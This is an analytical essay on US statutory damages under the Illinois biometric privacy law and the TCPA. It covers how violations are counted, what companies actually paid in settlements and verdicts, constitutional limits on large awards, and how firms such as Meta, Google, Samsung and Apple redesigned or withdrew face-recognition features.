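Huang proposes a way to avoid choosing one unit for every case. A criminal court can convict someone of five offenses and let the five prison sentences run concurrently. Huang suggests giving judges a similar option in civil cases. They would still record every violation, but could group repeated ones so that their fixed awards overlapped instead of adding up.

One of his examples is a factory that pollutes a lake. Suppose the first discharge kills all the fish, a loss of $100,000, and the law charges $100,000 per discharge. A factory that discharges waste five times would owe $500,000, although the last four discharges did no additional harm. It would also have no reason to confine the damage to one lake, since moving some discharges to a second lake would kill more fish without increasing the bill. Cutting the charge to $20,000 would give the right total for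 five discharges, but a factory that polluted once would pay only a fifth of the harm. With concurrent damages, the judge could award $100,000 for each ruined lake.

A simple formula applies the same reasoning to fingerprints. If the first scan does harm *F* and each later scan does harm *v*, the total harm from *N* scans is

*H* = *F* + (*N* − 1) × *v*.

One award per person is correct if the later scans do no harm, as the dissent in *Cothron* believed, and one award per scan is correct if every scan does as much harm as the first. The actual harm may fall between these two cases, because repeated collection could increase the risk of misuse, a possibility the federal appeals court raised in Cothron's case. Suppose the first scan does $1,000 of harm and each later one adds $1, so that 1,000 scans do $1,999 of harm. One award per person would total $1,000, about half the harm, and one per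 scan would total $1 million, about 500 times the harm. A judge who grouped the scans into two awards of $1,000 would come within a dollar of the actual harm.

Judges can already reach a similar total under BIPA by using their discretion to reduce the sum per violation. Huang objects that such reductions can mislead later courts. If a judge awarded $2 per scan to an employee with 1,000 scans, another judge might apply the same $2 to a company that had scanned each customer once, and that company would pay only $2 per customer. With concurrent damages, the judge would keep the sum per violation at $1,000 and show openly which violations were grouped.

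Huang acknowledges that giving judges more discretion could produce bias or inconsistent results. It could also make a company's liability harder to predict. Legislatures would probably have to authorize concurrent statutory damages. Concurrent damages also wouldn't help where the statute's unit of violation was already too large, because they let a judge combine violations but not divide them.

Huang also considers units that violators don't notice. Someone who downloads friends' playlists without checking their length will not respond to a penalty for each song, even if each song harms a musician separately. Huang would sometimes count playlists instead, because a less accurate penalty that people notice may influence them more than an accurate one they ignore. This is less of a problem for BIPA, since employers can usually count both their workers and their scans.

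### When a company finds its error late

The choice of unit matters most once a company discovers that it has been breaking the law. Suppose an employer has 200 workers who each make four scans a day, and it learns after 200 working days that none of them signed a release. The table assumes negligence and leaves out damages for sharing the data. Its last row applies the $100 daily rate from the federal Wiretap Act, a law against intercepting communications, but not that Act's $10,000 minimum.

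| Unit and sum | Liability after 200 days | Cost of one more day |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per scan | $160 million | $800,000 |
| $1,000 per worker | $200,000 | $0 |
| $100 per worker per day | $4 million | $20,000 |

Counting each scan gives the employer a strong reason to stop at once, since the next scan costs as much as the first, but only while the business can still pay. If the business is worth $20 million, its liability reaches that amount after 25 days. From then on it is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay any further damages, so another day of scanning costs its owners nothing. A judge who limited the award to what the business could afford would not restore the incentive, because the extra scans would still not raise the award. Counting each scan therefore works better on a large company, or on a small one that finds its error within days.

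Counting violations by worker keeps the liability affordable, but the employer then owes nothing more for continuing to scan the same workers. It would still owe another $1,000 for each new worker it scanned without a release, and a court could order it to stop. Continuing knowingly could also turn a negligent violation into a reckless one, which would raise damages to $5,000 per worker and add $800,000 to the total. These pressures are probably enough when the fix is a signed form, but may not be when it is expensive, such as redesigning a chatbot, especially if the company thinks nobody could prove when it learned of the problem.

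Counting days would reward the employer for acting quickly without making its liability depend on how often workers clocked in. But with a daily unit, violations after the first each day add no damages. Huang cites a Wiretap Act case in which an appeals court held that it made no difference whether a company committed two violations in a day or 100.

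## From theoretical liability to money paid

A company that plays a recorded advertisement to 100,000 mobile phones without consent has a theoretical exposure of $50 million under the TCPA, but it will probably pay far less. It should decide how much to spend on prevention using the effective price per violation, which is the sum it eventually pays divided by the number of alleged violations. If it settles for $5 million, the effective price is $50 per call.

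### From complaint to payment

At first the company faces only one person's claim, for $500 or $1,500 per call. The claim grows to $50 million if a judge certifies a class action on behalf of everyone the company called. Karlsgodt (2013), who defends companies against such suits, writes in *Statutory Penalties and Class Actions* that fixed damages make certification easier because class members may not have to prove their individual losses. Another defense lawyer, speaking on the law firm Duane Morris's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), summed up the plaintiffs' lawyers' method as "file the case, certify the case, monetize the case."

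Suppose the judge has certified the class and the company thinks it has a 60% chance of losing at trial. If it loses, it thinks it is equally likely to pay the full $50 million or to have a judge cut the award to $10 million, for an average of $30 million. Its average loss from a trial is 60% of that, or $18 million, and the trial would cost another $2 million in legal fees. So it should be willing to settle for up to $20 million, or $200 per call. If certification had a 50% chance, the case was worth about half as much before the judge ruled.

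The plaintiffs' lawyers have reasons to settle too. They usually earn nothing if they lose, and they cannot collect more than the company has. If the company is worth $15 million, they gain little by holding out for $20 million.

The cost of a settlement also depends on what happens to unclaimed money, since most class members never file a claim. Suppose a $10 million settlement offers $100 to each of 100,000 people and 10% file claims. If the claimants divide the whole fund, the company still pays $10 million. If unclaimed money goes back to the company, it pays $1 million plus whatever it owes the lawyers.

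A judge must decide whether the settlement is fair to the class. Karlsgodt asks whether $1 million, $10 million or $100 million would be fair when the possible damages are $1 billion, and argues that any answer is arbitrary without guidance from the legislature. A federal judge in San Francisco faced this problem in a BIPA case over Facebook software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. In 2020 he declined to approve a $550 million settlement, partly because it was so far below the statutory sums. Facebook raised its offer to $650 million, and he approved the new settlement.

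### Two remedies for the same problem

Scheuerman (2009), in *Due Process Forgotten*, argues that class actions and statutory damages each solve the problem of small claims. A class action makes a $5 loss worth suing over by combining it with thousands of others, while statutory damages do so by replacing the $5 with a larger sum. Using both corrects twice for the same reluctance to sue, which Scheuerman, borrowing a phrase from the law professor Richard Epstein, calls "double counting."

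Her main examples come from a federal law that bars shops from printing a card's expiration date, or more than the last five digits of its number, on a receipt. Each willful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000. An Ikea store printed an expiration date on a customer's receipt, and the company corrected its machines less than a month later. The customer sued on behalf of 2.4 million people, which put the possible damages between $240 million and $2.4 billion. In a similar case against KB Toys, the minimum award would have been more than six times the company's net worth.

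Ikea argued that such an award would be unconstitutional, but the judge certified the class and left that question for the damages stage. Scheuerman objects that few cases get that far. Once a class is certified, a company will usually settle rather than risk ruin at trial, even if it thinks the claim has no merit. She wants judges to consider the constitutional limit before certification. Domino (2017), in *Certifying Statutory Class Actions in the Shadow of Due Process*, makes a similar proposal, arguing that companies could then afford to fight weak claims and would still have reason to obey the law.

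Some judges had already refused to certify the KB Toys case and several other class actions, partly because the damages would have ruined the defendant. But a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2010. The Ikea judge had pointed out its main drawback, that the more often a company broke the law, the harder it would be to hold accountable.

Scheuerman's argument is strongest when a class action covers nearly all of a company's violations, because the chance of payment is then too high to justify a large multiple of the harm. Damages would still need to exceed the harm, since 10,000 losses of twenty cents would not attract a lawyer, but the fixed sum could be much smaller than $500. At $20 each, a class of 10,000 people would have a claim for $200,000.

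Congress has sometimes capped total damages. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, statutory damages in a class action cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less. This prevents ruinous awards, but it makes violations cheap for a large company. If a class action covered a million violations, the debt collector would pay at most fifty cents in statutory damages for each one.

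Adam Levitt, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, defends statutory damages in the National Law Journal's *Arguing Class Actions* (2023). He argues that wasting someone's time is a real injury, but economists have no good way to price it, and that the harm from stolen data may not appear for years. Without a fixed sum, each side hires experts who reach very different totals. In the lawsuit over Capital One's data breach, he says, the difficulty of measuring losses contributed to a docket of 2,279 entries. He adds that judges can now reduce extreme awards, and that fixed sums make litigation more predictable for defendants.

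Levitt is right that fixed sums avoid an expensive argument about each victim's loss. His claim about predictability is less convincing, because a company that knows the damages are $500 per call still doesn't know whether a judge will enforce them. Other defenders of these suits say the cases usually settle for far less than the maximum. Karlsgodt answers that this hardly justifies threatening companies with bankruptcy, and that if nobody expects the full sum, the law should set a lower one.

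### When an award becomes unconstitutional

The U.S. Supreme Court has long read the Constitution's ban on taking property without due process of law as a limit on excessive penalties. The modern test for statutory damages comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). A railroad had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and each won $75 under an Arkansas law, about 114 times her loss. The Court upheld the awards and said that a penalty is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable." Judges applying this test should consider the public interest, the "numberless opportunities" for overcharging passengers, and the need to make railroads obey the law.

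This test rarely helps defendants. Ten years earlier the Court had allowed Texas to collect $1,623,500 from an oil company for breaking antitrust laws, mostly from a penalty of $1,500 a day for 1,033 days. Scheuerman found only one case from that period in which the Court struck down such an award, which was $6,300 in penalties against a telephone company that had acted reasonably and in good faith.

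None of these cases involved millions of victims in a class action. In 2019, an appeals court applied the *Williams* test to an enormous TCPA award for the first time. The marketing firm ccAdvertising had placed 3,242,493 recorded calls in about a week to promote a film. According to the law firm Severson, the trial judge had already ruled against ccAdvertising as a matter of law when the jury found for the other defendants, so the jury did not set the damages. At $500 per call, ccAdvertising owed $1,621,246,500. The judge reduced this to $10 per call, or $32,424,930.

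In *Golan v. FreeEats.com, Inc* (2019), Judge Grasz upheld the reduction. The appeals court agreed with the plaintiffs that the TCPA does not let judges award less than $500 for an unlawful recorded call, so the reduction rested on the Constitution alone. The court noted that ccAdvertising had plausibly believed its calls were lawful, and that only about 7% of them reached the question about the film. These are sensible reasons for reducing the award, but they don't explain why the right figure was $10 per call rather than $1 or $100.

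In the other leading case, *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a company that sold weight-loss products used recorded calls to win back former customers and sales agents. ViSalus chose not to settle, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *ViSalus to Pay $925 Million Award for Alleged TCPA Violations* (2020), and went to trial against a class of about 800,000 people. The jury counted 1,850,440 unlawful calls, and the court multiplied that number by $500 to reach $925,220,000.

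Insurance Journal (2020) reported that ViSalus called this a "death sentence" and asked for less than a dollar per call. Judge Michael Simon refused, writing that under the company's reasoning a constitutional penalty "becomes unconstitutional if the defendant commits the violation enough times." This is a serious objection to any cap on total damages, because a cap reduces the penalty per violation most for whoever commits the most violations.

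In 2022 an appeals court nevertheless told him to reconsider. Judge Tallman (2022), in *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, accepted that $500 per call was constitutional but held that the total might not be. Adding up the awards can produce a sum that far exceeds what compensation and deterrence require, so that most of it is punishment. The opinion listed seven factors for judges to weigh:

- the amount each plaintiff receives
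- the total award
- the nature and persistence of the violations
- how much the defendant was at fault
- awards in similar cases
- whether the violations were substantive or technical
- the other circumstances of the case

Tallman stressed that a total would fail this test "only very rarely," because Congress could have capped TCPA class actions and chose not to.

The appeals court declined to apply the stricter limits on punitive damages, which Scheuerman would have used. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, explains that under those limits, an award of more than four times the compensation may be close to unconstitutional. Sidak estimated that an unwanted message does at most 70.7 cents of harm, so four times the harm would be less than $3. That would be too little to deter a company that expected to pay for only one violation in a hundred.

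The trial court has since avoided setting an amount. In February 2024 it ordered the parties to notify class members and process their claims first. If 15% or fewer of the class responded, as is typical, the total would probably raise no constitutional concern, and the court might return the unclaimed money to ViSalus. A 15% response would cost the company about $139 million, or $75 for each unlawful call. Klotz, whose firm defends companies, complains that the court did not explain why $139 million would be acceptable. The approach is also an odd way to deter violations, because the amount ViSalus pays would depend on how many class members file claims.

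*Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation*, decided on remand in the Northern District of California in 2025, concerned a drink called Joint Juice, whose maker had misled New York customers about its benefits. The company sold them 166,249 units for nearly $1.5 million, and they sought $500 per unit, or $83.1 million, under a state law against false advertising. Applying *Wakefield*, the judge awarded $50 per unit, or $8.3 million. He thought the larger sum was too far removed from the law's purposes, particularly as the company no longer sold the drink.

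A judge may cut an award of hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company can't predict from these cases by how much. The reduction was 98% for ccAdvertising and 90% for Premier Nutrition, and it would be 85% for ViSalus if 15% of the class claimed and the rest of the money went back to the company. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that *Wakefield* does not require any reduction.

### What companies have paid

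*Krakauer v. Dish Network* shows that a court can enforce close to the full statutory sum. A contractor selling Dish's satellite television made 51,119 calls to numbers on the national do-not-call list. In 2017 a jury awarded $400 per call, and the judge tripled it because the violations were willful. An appeals court upheld the award in 2019.

*Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, the first BIPA case to reach a jury, involved truck drivers who had scanned their fingerprints to enter the railway's yards. The jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one per driver, and the judge ordered BNSF to pay $228 million. He later withdrew the award because BIPA damages are discretionary, as *Cothron* had indicated, and a jury should have set the amount. BNSF settled for $75 million before a second trial.

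Most of the other large cases ended without a trial. Capital One and several debt collectors paid $75.5 million over automated calls to about 17.5 million people. Facebook's $650 million settlement covered about 6.9 million Illinois users. TikTok paid $92 million to settle privacy claims by some 89 million Americans, about 1.4 million of whom were in Illinois and could rely on BIPA. Google paid $100 million over software that grouped similar faces in Google Photos.

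Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition search engine from photographs on the internet, could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the class a 23% stake in the company instead. The stake was worth $51.75 million, at a valuation of $225 million, when a federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. Its eventual value depends on how well Clearview does, so class members now benefit if the company prospers.

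The table shows the exposure at the lower and higher statutory rates, based on one violation per person in the BIPA cases and one call per person for Capital One. The sizes of the Google and Clearview classes are uncertain, so their rows use assumed figures of 6.4 million people for Google (about half the population of Illinois) and 100 million Americans for Clearview.

| Case | Violations or people | Theoretical exposure | Paid or ordered | Effective price |
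|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish (TCPA) | 51,119 calls | $25.6 million to $76.7 million | $61.3 million | $61.3m ÷ 51,119 = $1,200 per call |
| ccAdvertising (TCPA) | 3.24 million calls | $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion | $32.4 million | $32.4m ÷ 3.24m = $10 per call |
| Capital One (TCPA) | 17.5 million people | $8.8 billion to $26.3 billion | $75.5 million | $75.5m ÷ 17.5m = $4.31 per person |
| BNSF (BIPA) | 45,600 drivers | $45.6 million to $228 million | $75 million | $75m ÷ 45,600 = $1,645 per driver |
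| Facebook (BIPA) | 6.9 million people | $6.9 billion to $34.5 billion | $650 million | $650m ÷ 6.9m = $94 per person |
| TikTok (BIPA and other laws) | 89 million people | $1.4 billion to $7 billion for Illinois alone | $92 million | $92m ÷ 89m = $1.03 per person |
| Google Photos (BIPA) | 6.4 million people (assumed) | $6.4 billion to $32 billion | $100 million | $100m ÷ 6.4m = $16 per person |
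| Clearview AI (BIPA and other laws) | 100 million people (assumed) | Unclear, as most were outside Illinois | Stake worth $51.75 million | $51.75m ÷ 100m = $0.52 per person |

The TikTok figure is an average across states, and Illinois users who filed claims received six times as much as users elsewhere. Even if the whole $92 million had gone to people in Illinois, they would have received only $66 each. The ccAdvertising figure is the amount the court ordered, which the firm may not have been able to pay.

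Companies paid more than $1,000 per violation in the two cases with about 50,000 violations, and less than $100 in all the cases with millions. One explanation is that settlements are limited by what a company can pay and what a judge will approve, and neither rises in proportion to the number of victims. But Dish and BNSF, the defendants in the two smaller cases, also lost at trial. The judge found the violations in Dish's case willful, and the jury found BNSF's reckless or intentional, so the size of the class may not be the main reason they paid more. If it is, large companies in effect get a volume discount. Facebook paid more than eight times as much as BNSF, but for about 150 times as many people.

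These cases are also unusually prominent. A fair average would include companies that won, settled quietly for small sums or were never sued, and it would almost certainly be lower than the table suggests.

### The price to plan for

A company deciding how much to spend on compliance should ignore the statutory sum and estimate what a violation will cost it on average. If *q* is the chance of a lawsuit that ends in payment, *S* the likely payment, *L* the company's own legal costs and *N* the number of violations, the expected price per violation is roughly

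*P* = *q* × (*S* + *L*) / *N*.

Suppose an app scans the faces of a million users without their written consent. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to pay Facebook's rate of $94 per person, plus $6 million in legal costs. Its expected cost is 20% of $100 million, or $20 per user. This is a fiftieth of the $1,000 in the statute, but far more than the cost of an electronic consent form. On these figures, a precaution that cost $50 per user would cost the company more than it saved, even if it prevented the violation completely.

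The number of people who file claims should not usually affect the calculation of what a company pays per user. About 1.6 million people claimed a share of Facebook's $650 million settlement and were due to receive at least $345 each. Facebook still paid $94 per user, because it would have owed the same total whether one million people claimed or six million. The claims rate changes what the company pays only when unclaimed money returns to it.

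Two companies with the same expected payment can face very different risks, and so have different incentives to invest in safety. Suppose one is certain to pay $10 million, while another has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion and otherwise owes nothing. Each owes $10 million on average. But if each business is worth $200 million, the second company's owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $2 million, and they have less reason to pay for precautions than the first company's owners do. The second company's managers may want more precautions than its owners, since they could lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy, and its lenders may insist on precautions too. A small chance of ruin can therefore lead to too little care or too much, depending on who makes the decision.

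Much of the variation also has little to do with how careful a company was. Buhai's *Statutory Damages* compares two women who illegally downloaded music. One owed $22,500 for thirty songs. A jury ordered the other to pay $1.92 million for twenty-four, although she eventually owed $220,000. Joint Juice's customers sought $91 million when their case first went to trial in federal court. In a New York state court, which does not allow statutory damages in such class actions, they could have recovered only about $1.4 million.

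ViSalus lost partly because of its own legal strategy. Nearly two months after the verdict, the FCC retroactively waived the written-consent rule that the company's calls had violated. The waiver might have defeated many of the claims, but ViSalus had given up the argument that it had consent, so the courts refused to consider that defense. A company that sees outcomes like these may reasonably decide to put additional money into better lawyers rather than compliance.

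Companies normally insure against rare, large losses. Insurance would replace the small chance of ruin with a regular premium, and insurers might charge careful companies less. But American insurers have largely withdrawn from these risks. In 2005 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced an exclusion for claims under the TCPA and similar laws, and the exclusion later became part of the standard policy for general business liability.

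Insurers took longer to exclude BIPA claims. In *West Bend Mutual Insurance v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* (2021), the Illinois Supreme Court required an insurer to defend a tanning salon that had allegedly shared a customer's fingerprint data. The policy excluded violations of laws on sending messages, and the court held that BIPA was not such a law. Insurers responded by adding explicit exclusions for biometric data.

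A company with such an insurance exclusion pays for its own violations, which gives it a stronger reason to avoid them if it can afford to pay. A small company may go bankrupt instead. The exclusion also removes the scrutiny of an insurer, which might have asked to see the company's consent forms before selling it a policy.

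## How firms changed their products and where they offered them

A company that expects to pay $20 for each user whose face it scans unlawfully can respond in three ways. It can comply, for example by adding a consent screen or by publishing a data-deletion schedule and following it. It can redesign the product so that the law no longer covers it. Or it can withdraw, by switching off a feature or refusing to sell a product where the law applies. Redesign and withdrawal are both forms of avoidance, meaning the company escapes the law's scope instead of meeting its requirements.

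The company has reason to choose whichever response costs it least, which may not be the best one for anybody else. Suppose a feature earns the company $4 per user, and users value it at $30 but won't pay extra for it. If getting the required consent costs $6 per user, the company will drop the feature, although its users lose far more than the consent would have cost. If engineers can redesign the product for $3 per user so that the law no longer covers it, the company will keep the feature and earn $1 per user. The people it scans are then safer only if the redesign also protects them.

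### Consent screens for camera filters

In May 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched off some of its augmented reality effects in Illinois and Texas. These effects include avatars, and filters that draw masks and other images over a user's face. According to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022), users in both states would see a "temporarily unavailable" message instead. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that filters stayed on if they only changed a picture's colors.

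Meta denied that the effects used facial recognition or that either state's law covered them. It said it had suspended them to "prevent meritless and distracting litigation," according to The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022). The effects returned to Texas about a week later, but users first had to agree to a new prompt, according to CBS News' *Instagram filters back in Texas, but users must opt in*. The radio station KTRH (2022) reported that the prompt requested permission for Instagram to use the camera "to position effects on your face, eyes and hands" and included a statement that the technology was not facial recognition. Meta had promised to bring the effects back in Illinois in the same way.

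Meta therefore went from withdrawing the effects to complying with the law within days, at least in Texas, probably because a consent screen was cheap to build. Meta linked the withdrawal to lawsuits. The Texas attorney general had sued it under that state's law, and in Illinois, Facebook had already agreed to pay private plaintiffs $650 million. The Texas suit may have determined when Meta acted, but it can't fully explain why Meta also switched off the effects in Illinois.

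### Features that Google leaves out in Illinois

A consent screen suits a camera filter because the person whose face it tracks is usually holding the phone. BIPA requires a release from the person scanned, who with other products may not be the user. Google's Nest doorbells and cameras, for example, offer "familiar face detection," which alerts owners when the camera detects an unfamiliar face at their home. An owner could sign a release, but a courier walking up to the door could hardly sign one before being scanned.

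Google does not offer familiar face detection on Nest cameras in Illinois. In its customer help page *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, Google explains that state legislation may affect the feature's use there and that it has "disabled it as a precaution." This is better evidence of cause than most companies provide, because Google gives a reason and treats one state differently from the rest of the country. Google doesn't mention damages, but they are a plausible reason for its caution. If 200 different visitors passed a camera in a year and a court held Google responsible for scanning each of them without consent, Google could theoretically owe at least $200,000 for that one camera.

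The evidence is weaker for Google Photos. Google has added a tool that edits a picture when the user describes the change they want, but not in Illinois or Texas. The news site 9to5Google attributes this to the tool's reliance on face grouping, which gathers pictures of the same person and which Google has said it doesn't offer in those states. When the Houston Chronicle asked about the tool, Google gave no reason and said it was working out how to reach more users. The link to liability is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Google had paid $100 million to settle BIPA claims over face grouping and had also settled a suit that Texas brought in 2022.

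A firm can also withdraw only part of a feature. Google told owners of its Clips camera that in Illinois the device could not download and analyze their pictures from Google Photos, but could still learn familiar faces in other ways. The notice gave no reason, so the only evidence that Illinois law led to the restriction is that it applied in Illinois.

Anja Lambrecht, a marketing professor at London Business School, argues that such decisions can leave consumers worse off. She made the argument in *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, an interview published by Analysis Group, a litigation consultancy where she is an academic affiliate. Her examples are the Nest doorbell and Meta's filters. She says some people care little about privacy and a lot about a useful feature, while others care about privacy but would still rather have the feature. She thinks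 the 2024 limit of one recovery per person may not persuade companies to bring features back, because people can still sue without showing harm.

Lambrecht's point is sound, but she doesn't estimate how much consumers lose. Her employer in the interview also sells expertise to parties in these lawsuits. And she discusses losses to people who use the product, while a doorbell camera mostly scans people who don't. If an owner would pay $20 a year for face detection and the camera scans 200 visitors a year, withdrawing the feature does more harm than good unless the average visitor would pay more than ten cents to avoid the scan. Reasonable people could disagree about whether visitors would pay that much. Google and its customers have little reason to find out, since the visitors don't pay them.

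### Keeping face templates on the phone

Samsung's phones group pictures by face, much as Google Photos does outside Illinois and Texas. Samsung kept the feature in Illinois without asking for written consent. In August 2026 it won the lawsuit over the feature because the plaintiffs could not show that the face data ever left their phones.

The complaint in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* described the Gallery app that Samsung installs on its phones before selling them. When a user saves a picture, the app scans it for a face and measures the size and spacing of features such as the eyes, nose and chin. It converts these measurements into numbers, called a face template, that are distinctive enough to identify the person. It compares the template with those from other pictures on the phone and groups the pictures that match. The plaintiffs alleged that users could not turn this off,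 and that Samsung had no policy for destroying the templates.

The federal appeals court that covers Illinois assumed that BIPA protects such templates and considered only whether Samsung possessed or collected them. The Act doesn't define either word. Illinois courts had interpreted possession as control, and *Cothron* had observed that the verbs in the consent rule, such as "collect" and "capture," "all mean to gain control." The judges concluded that Samsung had duties under these rules only if it had some control over the templates.

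The plaintiffs argued that it did, because Samsung alone decided what the app recorded and how the phone stored it. They relied on *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a 2021 decision about Apple's Photos app, which also finds and groups faces. The trial judge in that case had let the claims proceed on the basis of four allegations:

- Apple kept the faceprints in databases on the device that users could not open.
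- Users could not delete the faceprints or disable the feature.
- They had to accept the scanning in order to use the device.
- Only Apple could access the data or stop the collection.

The appeals court preferred the reasoning in two cases that companies had won. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), a federal trial judge dismissed claims over face-scanning software in Windows. The judge thought Microsoft's control of the software was different from control of the scans, and that the plaintiff had confused "providing the tool" with "using the tool." In *Barnett v. Apple Inc.* (2022), the Appellate Court of Illinois considered the fingerprint and face scans that unlock Apple devices. It held that users capture their own data with the device, and that the plaintiffs had mistaken the product for the company.

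Judge Lee, who wrote the *Samsung* opinion, illustrated the distinction with a camera lucida, a prism that projects a person's image onto paper so an artist can trace it. An artist might fill a portfolio with accurate portraits, but the company that sold the prism would not control them. The opinion conceded that the example might stretch the law too far. The example also leaves out an important difference, which is that a phone company, unlike a prism maker, can usually change how its product works after selling it by updating the software.

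*Barnett* is also an imperfect comparison. The users in that case scanned themselves, and could disable the feature and delete the data. Samsung's users allegedly could do neither, and many of the faces in their pictures belonged to friends or strangers. The appeals court thought it mattered more that the complaint didn't show Samsung could access, change or use the templates. Users had once been able to back up their pictures to Samsung's servers, but the court refused to infer that the templates were backed up too. Samsung's warning in its privacy policy that it "may collect" biometric data didn't help the plaintiffs either.

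The judges recognized that customers know much less than Samsung about how its software works, but still expected the plaintiffs to find specific facts in patents and other public documents before demanding the company's internal records. This gives companies a reason to say little about where their products send face data, even though the law requires disclosure.

### Encrypted copies on Apple's servers

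The lawsuit over Apple's Photos app is now a class action in which as many as 6.5 million people could seek damages. When the judge certified the class in June 2026, she pointed to evidence that Apple automatically uploaded faceprints to its iCloud service (Beecher Local, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, 2026). Apple replied at a hearing in August that it encrypts the data before it leaves the device (Swift, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*, 2026).

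On September 30, almost eight weeks after Samsung's victory, the judge ruled that this did not end the case (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). She held that Apple could control data on its own servers without being able to read them, because it could still lock, move or delete them. She left open the factual dispute over whether Apple also controls the faceprints that remain on people's devices.

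The table compares the two Apple products with Samsung's. The entries for Samsung and for user choice in Apple Photos come from the plaintiffs' allegations.

| Product | Whose body it scans | Where the data are | Can users switch it off? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple fingerprint and face unlock | The user's | On the device | Yes | Apple won in 2022 |
| Samsung Gallery | Anyone in a picture | On the device | No | Samsung won in 2026 |
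| Apple Photos | Anyone in a picture | On the device and, encrypted, on Apple's servers | No | Unresolved |

So far, the results of these lawsuits have depended more on where the data are than on how much choice people had. If Apple loses, 6.5 million awards of $1,000 would come to $6.5 billion, while a company that never receives the data may owe nothing. A company designing a new app therefore has a strong reason to do just enough to fall outside BIPA, which then gives it no further reason to reduce the remaining risks.

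### Whether the redesign protects anyone

Keeping templates on phones reduces the risk of leaks, one of the dangers that led Illinois to pass the Act. If a company stores millions of templates on its servers, one break-in could expose them all, but a thief would have to break into phones one at a time. A company that can't access the templates also can't sell or share them. A consent form would not provide these benefits, since a database of fingerprints collected with consent is just as easy to steal.

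However, the design does not protect the power to refuse that was at stake in *Rosenbach*. A woman in the background of a stranger's photograph does not know that the phone has measured her face. The phone's owner may not know either, and Samsung's customers allegedly could stop it only by giving up the camera and the Gallery app.

The *Samsung* ruling may also have weakened the incentive to offer an off switch. In *Hazlitt*, the lack of one counted as evidence that Apple controlled the data, but Samsung won without one. In *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown still recommends that businesses let users disable biometric features and delete the data. It also suggests adding consent screens and deletion policies where feasible, in case a court rejects the defense that the company does not collect or possess the data. Companies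 that follow this advice when they redesign their products will comply with some of BIPA's requirements. But Apple, which also used that defense, accepted that it had neither obtained written consent from Illinois users of Photos nor adopted a deletion policy for the faceprints.

### Whether the law caused it

It is less clear that BIPA led companies to keep face data on phones in the first place. The law firm Mayer Brown writes that businesses have "for years" explored such designs to reduce their legal risk. The firm advises such businesses, so it is well placed to know, but it names no product, and its advice is more valuable if the strategy is common.

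The timing is consistent with a response to the law but is weak evidence of one. Plaintiffs began bringing BIPA cases in 2015, and according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle*, the complaint in *Hazlitt* alleged that Apple devices had collected faceprints since 2016. Apple would have needed to start designing the feature before then, when few companies had paid anything under the Act. There are also good commercial reasons to process pictures on a phone, since it works offline, saves the cost of servers, and lets the company advertise its respect for privacy.

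Google's missing features allow a comparison between Illinois and other states, but phone makers generally sell the same software everywhere, so on-device processing allows no such comparison. *Barnett* and *Samsung* also came years after the products they concerned, and could only reward a choice the companies had already made. The link between liability and Apple's and Samsung's original designs is only an inference, and not a particularly strong one. The rulings may have more influence on later products. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s Illinois Biometric Privacy Win Expands Compliance Tools* reports that defense lawyers said they could use the reasoning in *Barnett* to advise clients.

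### Dialers that wait for a click

Telemarketers have redesigned their equipment too, with less benefit to the public. The TCPA's restriction on autodialers covers only equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator." This definition made sense in 1991, when a machine might call every number in an area code from 0000 upward. Companies later preferred to call lists of customers or likely buyers. The FCC extended the definition to some newer equipment, including predictive dialers, which call numbers from a list and estimate when an employee will be free to talk.

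Firms can get around the restriction by having a person start each call. In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), a federal trial judge in New Jersey considered a system that could not place a call until a "clicker agent" intervened by hand. The judge held that it was not an autodialer, according to *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY*, a post on TCPAWorld, a blog by lawyers who defend companies.

An employee who clicks once every five seconds starts 720 calls an hour, so at a wage of $18 an hour, each click costs 2.5 cents. That is far less than the $10 ccAdvertising ended up owing for each of its unlawful calls. The clicks may slow a company down a little, but recipients' phones still ring. No company statement shows that liability explains the design, but the inference is stronger than it is for on-device processing, because it is hard to see why else anyone would add a person to a machine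 that can dial by itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court then made the trick largely unnecessary in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The case arose from security messages that Facebook texted to Noah Duguid whenever someone tried to log in to an account linked to his number. Duguid had no Facebook account and could not get the messages to stop. He claimed that Facebook had used an autodialer. Facebook answered that it had sent the messages to numbers in its records and had not generated any numbers at random or in sequence.

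The dispute was over whether the phrase about a number generator applied to storing numbers as well as producing them. A federal appeals court in California had ruled that it applied only to producing them, so a system that stored a list and dialed it automatically was also an autodialer. The justices unanimously held that it applied to both, partly because the appeals court's broader definition could make virtually every modern mobile phone an autodialer.

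After *Duguid*, a company that calls or texts people from an ordinary customer list is usually outside the autodialer rule, whether or not a person clicks to start each call or text. In *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, the law professor Amanda Shanor described the equipment the rule still covers as obsolescent. According to TCPAWorld's *BAD FACTS BAD LAW*, autodialer claims have been "withering away" since the decision, while other TCPA filings have soared. The blog gives no figures, but the trend is consistent with plaintiffs' lawyers moving to the parts of the Act they could still use.

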